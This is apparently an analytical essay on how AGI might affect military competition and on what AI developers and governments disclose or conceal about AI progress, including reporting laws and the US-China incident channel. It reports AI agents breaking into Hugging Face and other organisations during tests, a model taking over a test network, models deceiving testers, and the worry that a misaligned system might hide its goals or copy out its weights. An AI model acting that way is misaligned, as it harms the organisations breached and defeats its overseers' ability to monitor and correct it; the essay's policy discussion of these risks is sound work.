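The political scientist Alex Weisiger makes a similar case about conventional war in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), arguing that opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. If an attacker chooses between two equally good routes by tossing a coin, a defender who can guard only one will guess wrong half the time, however good its software. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 relied on a brilliant deception, but if the French and British had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. Weisiger thinks an AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

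He expects faster decisions to bring limited gains as well. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to new countermeasures, including jamming and even simple nets. A weapon that gave one side a large advantage would become the other side's main target, and its owner would have to keep replacing it. Battlefield victory would not decide the political outcome either. The United States had ample military strength in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted.

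Weisiger's coin toss works only if the two routes are about equally good. If one is much better, an attacker who picks at random will often take the worse one. Adaptation also takes time. American contractors retrained some of Maven's detectors overnight, but building a new kind of jammer and distributing it to an army takes much longer, and a short war might end first.

Weisiger concedes that cyber conflict is the most plausible exception to his argument. He wrote in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's later takeover of AISI's undefended test network strengthens the case for that exception. But he also notes that Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons in Ukraine and never came close to disabling the country.

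Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs, doubts the premise of this discussion. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He argues that war depends on judgement about goals and values, which remains a human function because machines have nothing at stake. He also points out that AI companies and defence contractors can sell more by exaggerating what AGI will do. This warning applies to Pruet and colleagues, who work for OpenAI.

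A forecast can still be true if the forecaster has a motive to exaggerate. Lindsay uses AGI to mean one system that surpasses people in all areas of cognition, but a state could gain a great deal from a system that fell well short of this. A program that finds flaws in a rival's networks can be useful without judging the purpose of the war, because its operators decide that. Lindsay's point about judgement is a better objection to letting a model choose strategy. Payne's crisis games give it some support, since a model that had played cautiously became ruthless in its play when it faced a deadline.

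### How slowly armies absorb general technology

Even a very capable system helps an army only once the army has reorganised to use it. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied electricity as a precedent in *Engines of Power* (2021), argue that general-purpose technologies affect many parts of military life at once, but after long delays and largely through gains in the wider economy. Armies with a strong civilian industry behind them therefore benefit most. Mitre likewise told the Senate that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it.

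If they are right, being first to build AGI may be worth less than it appears. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies build it first, then steal or copy what it could and count on using the technology better.

The main reason to expect faster adoption this time is that software spreads more easily than electrical machinery. The Pentagon had perhaps 80,000 AI users before GenAI.mil and up to 2 million a week nine months later, according to its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A general model can also help with its own adoption by writing the code that connects it to older systems and teaching staff how to use it. However, Fearon notes that turning even a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a working force requires building factories and making thousands of small decisions on which different offices have conflicting interests.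 Adoption will therefore probably be much faster in office work and cyber operations than in anything that has to be manufactured.

### Three ways progress could go

Pruet and colleagues describe three possibilities: gradual gains, an abrupt jump and, between them, what they call "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few fields. The value of a lead differs greatly among the three. The table uses a hypothetical example in which two rivals each have a military strength of 100 on an arbitrary scale and one is a year ahead in AI.

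| Case | What the year's lead is worth | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual: AI adds 5 points a year | 5 points for as long as the lead lasts | The rival can see what is coming and respond |
| Abrupt: AI adds nothing until it crosses a threshold, then 100 points | Nothing at first, then 100 points for a year | The leader may not be able to use the new ability within the year |
| Uneven: AI adds 100 points in cyber attack and 5 elsewhere | A great deal against a rival that depends on exposed networks, little against others | The rival can disconnect systems and repair flaws |

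A lead may also grow. METR found that AI had nearly doubled the pace of benchmark gains at Anthropic, which suggests how a company a year ahead could pull further away. In the gradual case, this makes a small advantage larger each year. In the abrupt case, the leader could reach a second threshold before its rival reaches the first. Pruet and colleagues think a leader has reason to protect its lead in both cases, but that the state behind has much more to fear in the abrupt one.

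How long a lead lasts will also depend on how much computing power is needed to reach a threshold. If reaching it takes far more than anyone has yet used, perhaps only the United States and China could do so, and other states might fall permanently behind. If it takes little, many states and even small groups would soon have the same ability, and the leader would have only a brief head start.

The evidence from 2026 fits the uneven case best. Models improved very quickly at attacking networks, while the trial with laboratory beginners found no clear benefit. But Pruet and colleagues observe that gains in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together, so the first developer to cross one threshold may cross several. An abrupt jump is easier to imagine in these tasks, which a model can complete on a computer, than in shipbuilding. Slow adoption may turn even a sudden advance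 in the laboratory into gradual change in the armed forces.

### What official planning assumes

American law requires the Pentagon to prepare for AGI but does not define it. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025) ordered the defence secretary to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee has to write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist and work out how commanders could override them. It must also forecast how AI might develop over several time horizons, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and plan defences against it. Because the law asks for several forecasts, it doesn't commit the Pentagon to expecting either gradual or abrupt progress.

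It is unclear how much the committee has done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met, although the law does not require an announcement. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and asked it to meet only once every three months. In March, Senator Jim Banks requested a briefing on the Pentagon's plans for the committee. In June, an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the Pentagon.

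Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" at a SpaceX site in Texas, according to the War Department, and ordered monthly reports on how quickly the Pentagon deploys AI. His focus on deployment fits the view that adoption matters more than invention. But he also listed testing and evaluation among the barriers to be treated as operational risks. If Weisiger is right that a military AGI would have blind spots that enemies could find, an army that adopts AI quickly and tests it little may lose some of the advantage it gains.

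In September, Stanley rejected calls for slower AI development as "unilateral disarmament". His argument is strongest if progress comes in jumps, because the United States could then lose the whole advantage through a short delay. If gains are gradual, it would lose much less from a delay of a few months. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September, and that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

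In a video released with his testimony, Mitre recommended that the government experiment with AI to find military uses, and that it plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. The steering committee could produce such plans. Its report is due by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part but may put the rest in a classified annex.

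## What governments and developers disclose or withhold about AI progress

AI companies tell the public much more about their models than armed forces do about theirs. Most of what the companies disclose is in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, which can run to hundreds of pages. The developer chooses when to publish a card, and its staff may have been using the model for months by then.

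### What system cards report

A typical system card from Anthropic or OpenAI gives the model's scores on public benchmarks and its results on tests of dangerous abilities, mainly in biology, chemistry, cyber attack and AI research. The developer compares those test results with thresholds in its own safety policy, above which it has promised stronger protections. The card also describes cases in which the model deceived testers or went beyond its instructions.

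Developers say much less about how they build their models than about what the models can do. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI published the model's scores on dozens of examinations but withheld its size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. This approach suits a company that has to persuade customers without helping competitors.

Some test results are secret too. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 covers nuclear weapons in a few lines. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, had been testing Anthropic's models since February 2024, but Anthropic does not publish the agency's findings. The agency's officials can recognise a dangerous answer because they know the classified facts, and a rival might learn from detailed public results which answers were right.

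Classified military uses are even harder to learn about. Pozniak and Sania point out that states hesitate to reveal where they use AI in diplomacy and security, and that suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons not to disclose failures, so the most consequential uses are the least visible. Pozniak and Sania suggest redacted system cards that describe a model's relevant properties without exposing secrets, and fictional scenarios that outsiders could use for testing.

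### The lag between internal and public models

Outsiders can seldom measure how long a developer has had a model, because developers rarely say when they started using it. The table shows the time between the earliest dated evidence of several models and their release. The figures for Mythos Preview and Astra are minimums, because each model existed before the first date.

| Model | Earliest dated sign | First release | Gap |
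|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | 14 March 2023, to paying subscribers | About seven months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR tested an early version in March 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | At least a week |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI discussed its risks on 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations | At least 27 days |
| Three unreleased Anthropic models | Finished training between July and October 2026 | None when METR studied them | Up to about three months by October |

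When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about three months earlier. A rival that judged OpenAI's progress by ChatGPT would have underestimated it by one model generation.

The same delay conceals more when progress is faster. If the length of tasks models can finish doubles every eight months, a company that waits three months before releasing a model could by then have a private one that handles tasks about 30% longer. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, the figure Faisal reports, the tasks would be nearly 80% longer. AISI found that models with public weights trailed by a further four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a rival that relies on them would be seven to ten months behind.

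News of Mythos Preview first came out by accident in late March 2026, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly accessible data store. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and published a system card, but offered access only to about a dozen launch partners, including Microsoft and Google, and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

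OpenAI released Astra in a similar way. It said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began giving selected organisations access two days later. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group can use the full cyber abilities.

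Both companies openly advertised an unusual ability but withheld the means of using it. A foreign government therefore learned roughly what the models could do but could not test the claim for itself, and had to rely on the developer or on AISI, which had access. A government that distrusts these sources might assume that the companies were exaggerating to attract customers or holding back something stronger.

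### Incidents that came to light late

Outsiders also learn late what models have done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report. It confirmed this publicly the next day, and about a week later it said the models had also targeted three other companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

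On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so the oldest breach may have happened three or four months before the disclosure. It isn't clear how long Anthropic had known about the breaches.

The two cases involve different kinds of delay. OpenAI did not know what its own agents had done until a week after the attack. It moved quickly once it found out, but the victim spoke about the attack before OpenAI did. A law that requires a company to report what it has discovered would not shorten that week-long delay. To get earlier warning, a government would need to have its own people watch the tests or require developers to monitor them more closely.

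### What Washington sees before the public

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called on major developers to submit models for US government review 30 days before releasing them. Officials had 60 days to decide how the review would work. The Standard reports that the deadline passed on 1 August without a public announcement, and that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta on 4 August to finish the process.

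The White House said it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for testing the cyber risks of frontier models, but it does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*, an opinion column. Outsiders therefore can't check what the testers look for or what result would delay a release. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Whether or not it is justified, such secrecy keeps information from Congress and the public as well as from foreign rivals.

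The review covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Companies in China, France and the United States release open models, whose weights anyone can download. The administration probably exempted these to avoid slowing American firms in their competition with China. The US government therefore gets no early access to new Chinese open models through the review, and receives their weights when the public does.

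Thirty days is also only a short part of the time between a model's first internal use and its release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release and submits it one month before release, officials first see it after two months. Participation is voluntary, and the June order does not appear to cover models that a company never intends to release. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that the country still has no predictable process in law for evaluating frontier models.

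The testers' independence is also unclear. The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could get urgent findings to the president faster, but it could also make the centre's public statements less credible abroad, because foreign governments would have more reason to suspect political influence.

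### Reporting duties and their exemptions

State and European laws now require developers to disclose some of the information they used to disclose by choice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and describe their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

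The act also covers models that a company has not released. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, so Californian officials may know about a company's concerns over an unreleased model when the public and foreign governments do not.

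Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A model that broke into a company's network and hurt nobody might not meet the definition, depending on how it had behaved towards its own developer.

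New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline. Large developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this threshold, which can be before training ends. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's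 control.

These duties largely do not cover military programmes. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the state's law lets companies redact published documents to protect national security. If a defence ministry trains a model entirely for its own use, neither law gives outsiders a right to know that the model exists.

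### Chinese practice

China's leading AI companies are in some ways more open than their American competitors. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of powerful models, so foreign governments can examine them for hidden behaviour. DeepSeek has also published technical details that OpenAI withholds. In a December 2024 report on its V3 model, DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and that the training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on DeepSeek's R1 model.

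Open weights show only what a company was willing to release on a particular day. A foreign government can test the released model without learning whether the company has a stronger one in private, whether it has given the army a modified copy, or how much computing power it has for running the model.

Chinese regulators receive more information about AI systems than the public does. Under rules from 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop such systems without offering them to the public in China, so they do not cover purely internal or military models. European and Californian rules have a similar gap, though Chinese officials have many informal ways to ask a company what it is doing.

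The Chinese state has also tried to control what its researchers reveal abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might disclose confidential information about China's progress or that the Americans might detain executives as a bargaining chip. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. DeepSeek had already published much of its method, so the concern about disclosing progress was about keeping capabilities secret.

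Less is known about programmes run by the Chinese state. In the best-documented recent case, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-led effort in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Engineers had finished it early that year but had not yet made working chips with it, and some recruits worked under false names inside the secure site. If the report is right, China kept a programme important to its future computing power out of public view for months after a major step. The report provides little evidence about whether the state also has a secret frontier model.

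### The incident channel between the United States and China

The Chinese and US governments have begun to discuss AI risks directly. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in New York, the Chinese commerce ministry announced on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

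Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China named it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026".

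*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. They would share testing methods, but neither would have to disclose the results for its own best models. For example, a country can explain how it tests whether a model can attack a power grid without revealing that one of its own models can.

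The incident channel could reveal more about a state's AI progress. Suppose an unreleased American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. A quick warning might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, but it would also disclose that the United States had a model able to carry it out. Such a warning would give away more when the rival knew less about the model, so a state has the least reason to use the channel for its most secret systems.

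Nobody has yet said publicly how the channel would deal with this. According to a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, the two sides still had to settle which incidents they must report, how fast, what information they share and what happens if one fails to report (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries the text). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements had not identified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

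Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or what counts as a major operation.

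UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the promised post-summit exchange for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. No account of the meeting seems to have appeared since, so it is unclear whether it took place.

### Which practices could stop at once

These practices differ in how easily a company or government could abandon them.

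| Practice | What it rests on | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with new frontier models in California | State law | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| Notices to the European Commission | EU law | EU lawmakers |
| Showing models to Washington 30 days early | An executive order and companies' cooperation | The president, or any company that declines |
| Limited release of the strongest models | Each developer's own policy | The developer |
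| Publishing the weights of Chinese models | Companies' choice, with the state's tolerance | The company or the Chinese government |
| The US–China incident channel | Parallel statements by the two governments | Either government |
| Human control of major military operations | A spoken understanding, as Bessent describes it | Either leader, without announcing it |

A president can quickly revoke disclosure rules set by executive order. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The state laws are harder to remove, but California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which would be little to a large developer that badly wanted to conceal a lead.

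Companies have already skipped voluntary disclosures when these were inconvenient. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California's law now requires companies to publish reports on their largest models, but only once they release them. A company that stopped releasing its best models would not have to publish any new reports on them. A Chinese developer could also end its open releases by not publishing the weights of its next model.

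## Arguments for and against concealing progress

Companies and governments could end much of this disclosure whenever they chose. Few writers discuss capability secrecy on its own. Most argue for or against "secrecy" or "openness" in general, and many of their reasons concern how a system works rather than how far a programme has progressed.

### Reasons to conceal

News of a success can spur a rival to try harder and help it decide what to research, so a state that wants to keep its lead should conceal its progress. Some American officials reasoned this way about the atomic bomb in the late 1940s. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, they thought even a general outline of the programme would save a rival time.

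Revealing that a programme has succeeded can spur a rival on without showing it how to succeed. Suppose a rival has ten candidate methods for building a more general system, only one of which works, and each takes six months to try. On average it will need 33 months to find the right one. If it learns only that somebody has succeeded, it will still need 33 months, but it is less likely to give up after several failures. If it learns which method worked, it will need six months. A state can therefore publish a benchmark score, which shows only that it has succeeded, and withhold the research paper that explains the method.

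Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. In his essay for the group, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he says he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and thinks the Chinese government will find out about milestones anyway. This is a good argument about the United States and China, which already compete hard, but a weaker one about a state that hasn't yet decided whether to build frontier models.

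A visible lead might also invite an attack. A government that expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage from AGI may decide to strike first, but it needs to know that the rival is getting close and where to aim. Hiding both would then make an attack less likely. Karl Mueller comes nearest to this argument in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where he describes three ways to avert a preventive attack:

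- protect and preempt, which makes an attack likely to fail
- threaten and respond, which makes it too costly
- reassure and reward, which makes the rival content to leave things as they are.

Mueller lists concealment and deception as forms of protection, along with active defences, hardened targets and spare capacity, but he means concealment that stops an attacker from aiming well. A government could hide where its data centres are and still publish its models' test results. Hiding the results too would help only if the rival suspected nothing, and Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. Concealment also makes it harder to reassure rivals. One proposal he cites would deliberately leave American AI facilities open to attack, because a state that others can punish is less frightening. This can't work if nobody knows where the facilities are. Mueller advises a leading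 state with a nervous rival to avoid overselling what AGI could do in war, which is a milder step than secrecy.

Some advantages last only while the enemy is unaware of them. If a model finds a flaw in a rival's radar network, the rival will repair the flaw as soon as it hears about it, so a state that wants to exploit the flaw must keep the discovery secret. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply similar reasoning to arms control in another chapter of the collection. Inspectors who checked a military AI system might see its algorithms, training data and patterns of use, and their governments could exploit any weakness they found.

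A state can usually protect such an advantage by keeping the particular flaw secret while admitting that its model is good at finding flaws. The admission may still lead the rival to check its radar network or disconnect it. Sometimes prompting such precautions is part of the purpose, as with Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. An announcement like this helps a company that wants flaws repaired, but it would ruin the plans of a government hoping to use them.

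A lagging state has a different reason to hide its progress. Its rival may demand more if it knows the state is weak, and will probably be more careful if it is unsure. The rival can't safely read silence as weakness, because strong states have the reasons just described for staying quiet. This answers the usual objection that silence reveals weakness because a strong state would prove its strength. The greater danger is that a rival that can't rule out a strong opponent may arm against one, as the United States did when it feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, leaving the lagging state further behind.

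Openness can also put dangerous abilities in the hands of criminals and terrorists. Brundage expects a period in which only the most capable models would make much difference to such people, and he wants safeguards on those models while society prepares. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that open models match closed ones within months, and that even well-meant openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. These are good reasons to withhold a dangerous model's weights but much weaker reasons to hide its existence, because the news that a model could help design a pathogen doesn't give anyone the model. Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do but terrorists can't get the weights.

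### Locking down the laboratories

The best-known case for secrecy at AI companies comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. His argument in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of a long essay he published in 2024, runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI may be only a few years away, and superintelligence will decide military competition between states.
2. A rival that steals the weights or the key algorithms can wipe out a lead that cost trillions of dollars.
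3. American laboratories cannot stop a determined intelligence agency from stealing them.
4. The leader needs a long lead to have time to make superintelligence safe.
5. The laboratories, with the government's help, must therefore adopt the security of a major weapons programme.

Aschenbrenner thought that a thief would gain little from GPT-4's weights, but that the weights of a model able to automate AI research would let China start its own rapid improvement at once. He thought algorithms were already worth protecting, because he estimated that better ones cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a country that kept its methods secret for two years would get as much from its chips as a rival would from about ten times as many.

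He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks, security clearances for staff, research in rooms built for classified work, and strict limits on what each team knows. He accepted that this would slow research. He argued that a company might refuse to lose 10% of its speed, but a country is better off keeping 90% of its progress as a lead over its rivals than moving faster and having no lead because everything leaks. A lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but one or two months would leave none.

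Nearly all of Aschenbrenner's argument concerns technical secrecy. A laboratory could guard its weights and methods as closely as he wants and still publish its models' test scores, much as an air force can announce an aircraft's speed without releasing the engine drawings. Dividing staff into sealed teams also makes capabilities more secret, because fewer people know how far the whole programme has got. Aschenbrenner touches on capability secrecy in one passing remark, where he is reassured by his belief that Beijing had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. This implies that an impressive public demonstration could do harm. The American and Chinese governments now hold official talks about advanced AI, so his reassurance is out of date.

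His critics doubt that the plan would work or be worthwhile. A later RAND report finds algorithmic ideas far harder to contain than model weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security good enough to stop a state would also greatly slow safety research, using up some of the time the lead was supposed to provide. One reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a leader can relax and work on safety only if it knows that it leads, and that if its rivals also keep their progress secret, it has to assume they may be level with it.

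Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within one to two years. By 2026 the best open models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tasks. Leaks could explain this, but so could good Chinese research, some of which DeepSeek has published. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

### Reasons to disclose

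Governments that can't see a rival's progress tend to assume the worst and prepare for it, so concealment can leave both sides less safe. Kreps bases this argument on the security dilemma. But openness reassures a rival only when the truth is less threatening than it feared. If Beijing thinks an American lead could be anything from nothing to a year, proof of a two-month lead will reassure it, but proof of an eleven-month lead will not. Vaynman and Volpe add that open commercial progress can serve as cover for military work, so a rival may stay suspicious of a country even if its companies publish a great deal.

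Deterrence works by changing what an enemy expects to happen if it attacks, so a state that wants its AI to deter must reveal some of what it can do. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but doesn't announce it in time to prevent an attack. This argument for disclosure is weaker if a state wants AI to help it win a war rather than prevent one, or if it already has a nuclear deterrent. Mueller also observes that an opponent can come right up to a precise red line, whereas a less precise threat might have kept it further away. This supports hinting at a capability rather than concealing it completely, because the opponent has to suspect something.

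Kokotajlo objects to secrecy mainly because outside scientists can't find faults in a system they don't know about. He guesses that a frontier ability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, which fits the seven months or so between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer because they fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and a shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a system with the wrong goals that the people in charge believe is safe.

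The main danger is that a very capable system with the wrong goals might try to prevent its makers from noticing them. Most faults do nothing to stop people from finding and repairing them. Kokotajlo thinks one failure of the first kind could be catastrophic. Insiders can miss simpler problems too, as OpenAI did at first when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal scores and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Companies would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe the system is safe, and let employees criticise it in public. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

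The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that secrecy can stop outsiders from making an AI system more powerful as well as from making it safer, so opening the system might speed up both kinds of work equally. He suggests that safety could still gain more, because developers get much less evidence when a system is unsafe than when it performs badly. They can therefore fool themselves more easily about safety, and outsiders would help to correct this. His suggestion is plausible, though nobody has measured the effect.

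Secrecy also gives a small group power over everyone else. If legislators and citizens don't know that a system exists, they can't object to how its owners use it. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to bring in the president early, because a president who has approved the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. Even well-meaning leaders might then misuse a system that obeyed them, for example by asking it how to avoid prosecution for their earlier reckless decisions. He also points out that the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, stayed secret from Congress but not from Soviet spies.

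A government could answer that it can brief selected legislators in private. That would help only if the legislators could understand the briefings and stop the project, and a president who controlled the briefings could leave out the worst news. Bostrom describes another objection, from people who think experts should lead the discussion. They worry that public debate about AI would be as heated and unproductive as Europe's debate about genetically modified crops. This is a better argument for careful public explanation than for secrecy, since the people in charge of a project have an interest in calling its critics uninformed.

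Finally, a state that hides its progress may lose other states' trust when they find out. They will then doubt its later statements, including true ones, and may refuse agreements that would have benefited everyone. The closest evidence in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* is about spying. The exposure of a Soviet spy in 1946 may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. Discovering a secret programme is less of a shock than discovering a spy, because governments expect one another to keep secrets. The damage depends largely on what the state said beforehand. Beijing would learn little about American honesty from discovering a model that Washington had never mentioned, but if Washington had denied having it, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the next warning sent through the two countries' incident channel.

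### What a developer might open

Bostrom distinguishes kinds of openness by what a developer shares, and judges each separately by its effect on two problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and making sure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

| What a developer opens | Main considerations | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and scientific ideas | Spreads benefits sooner, but makes the race closer | Good in the near term, risky as advanced AI approaches |
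| Data | Matters more to the race once everyone has the same algorithms | No separate verdict |
| Safety methods | Lets outsiders contribute and other developers benefit | Good, if it reveals little else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Helps society prepare, but may intensify the race | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Builds trust and favours projects whose aims many people share | Generally good |

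He worries about sharing source code because a close race leaves the leader little time for safety work. Suppose an AI system works, but its developer needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. A developer with a two-year lead can wait and stay ahead, but one with a four-month lead will fall behind if it waits. With enough competitors close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without the controls. The same problem arises if a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The concern probably applies to data too, since sharing it as well would remove one of the few remaining differences between competitors.

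A developer could try to get the advantages of both openness and secrecy by publishing now and stopping when advanced AI is near. But Bostrom notes that rivals won't treat openness as a promise to share the benefits of AI if the developer can withdraw it at the critical moment. A similar shift has since happened. When Bostrom wrote, the leading companies regularly published their research and OpenAI presented openness as part of its identity, but by 2024, according to Aschenbrenner, the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances.

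If developers are open about capabilities, a government can see when and where to step in, which makes nationalisation easier. Some developers would dislike this, so a company might hide its progress from its own government as well as from foreign ones. Openness about code, by contrast, makes nationalisation harder because it spreads the technology among many groups.

Bostrom sees a much stronger case for revealing how far a programme has got than for revealing how to copy it, though he thinks openness about expected progress could make a race worse. A post published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, slightly oversimplifies his view by describing him as in favour of openness about strategic information, in which it includes goals, forecasts and timelines.

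### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

Kreps and Brundage both fear a crisis between states as AI advances, but they disagree about what would cause it. Kreps blames the long period before AGI arrives, rather than the race itself, because governments are then unsure of their rivals' strength and red lines. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge one another. She therefore wants fast development, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. Tracking computing power and energy use could provide some of that openness. She also hopes that, before leaders commit to a blockade or a round of sanctions, AGI would simulate how it might escalate.

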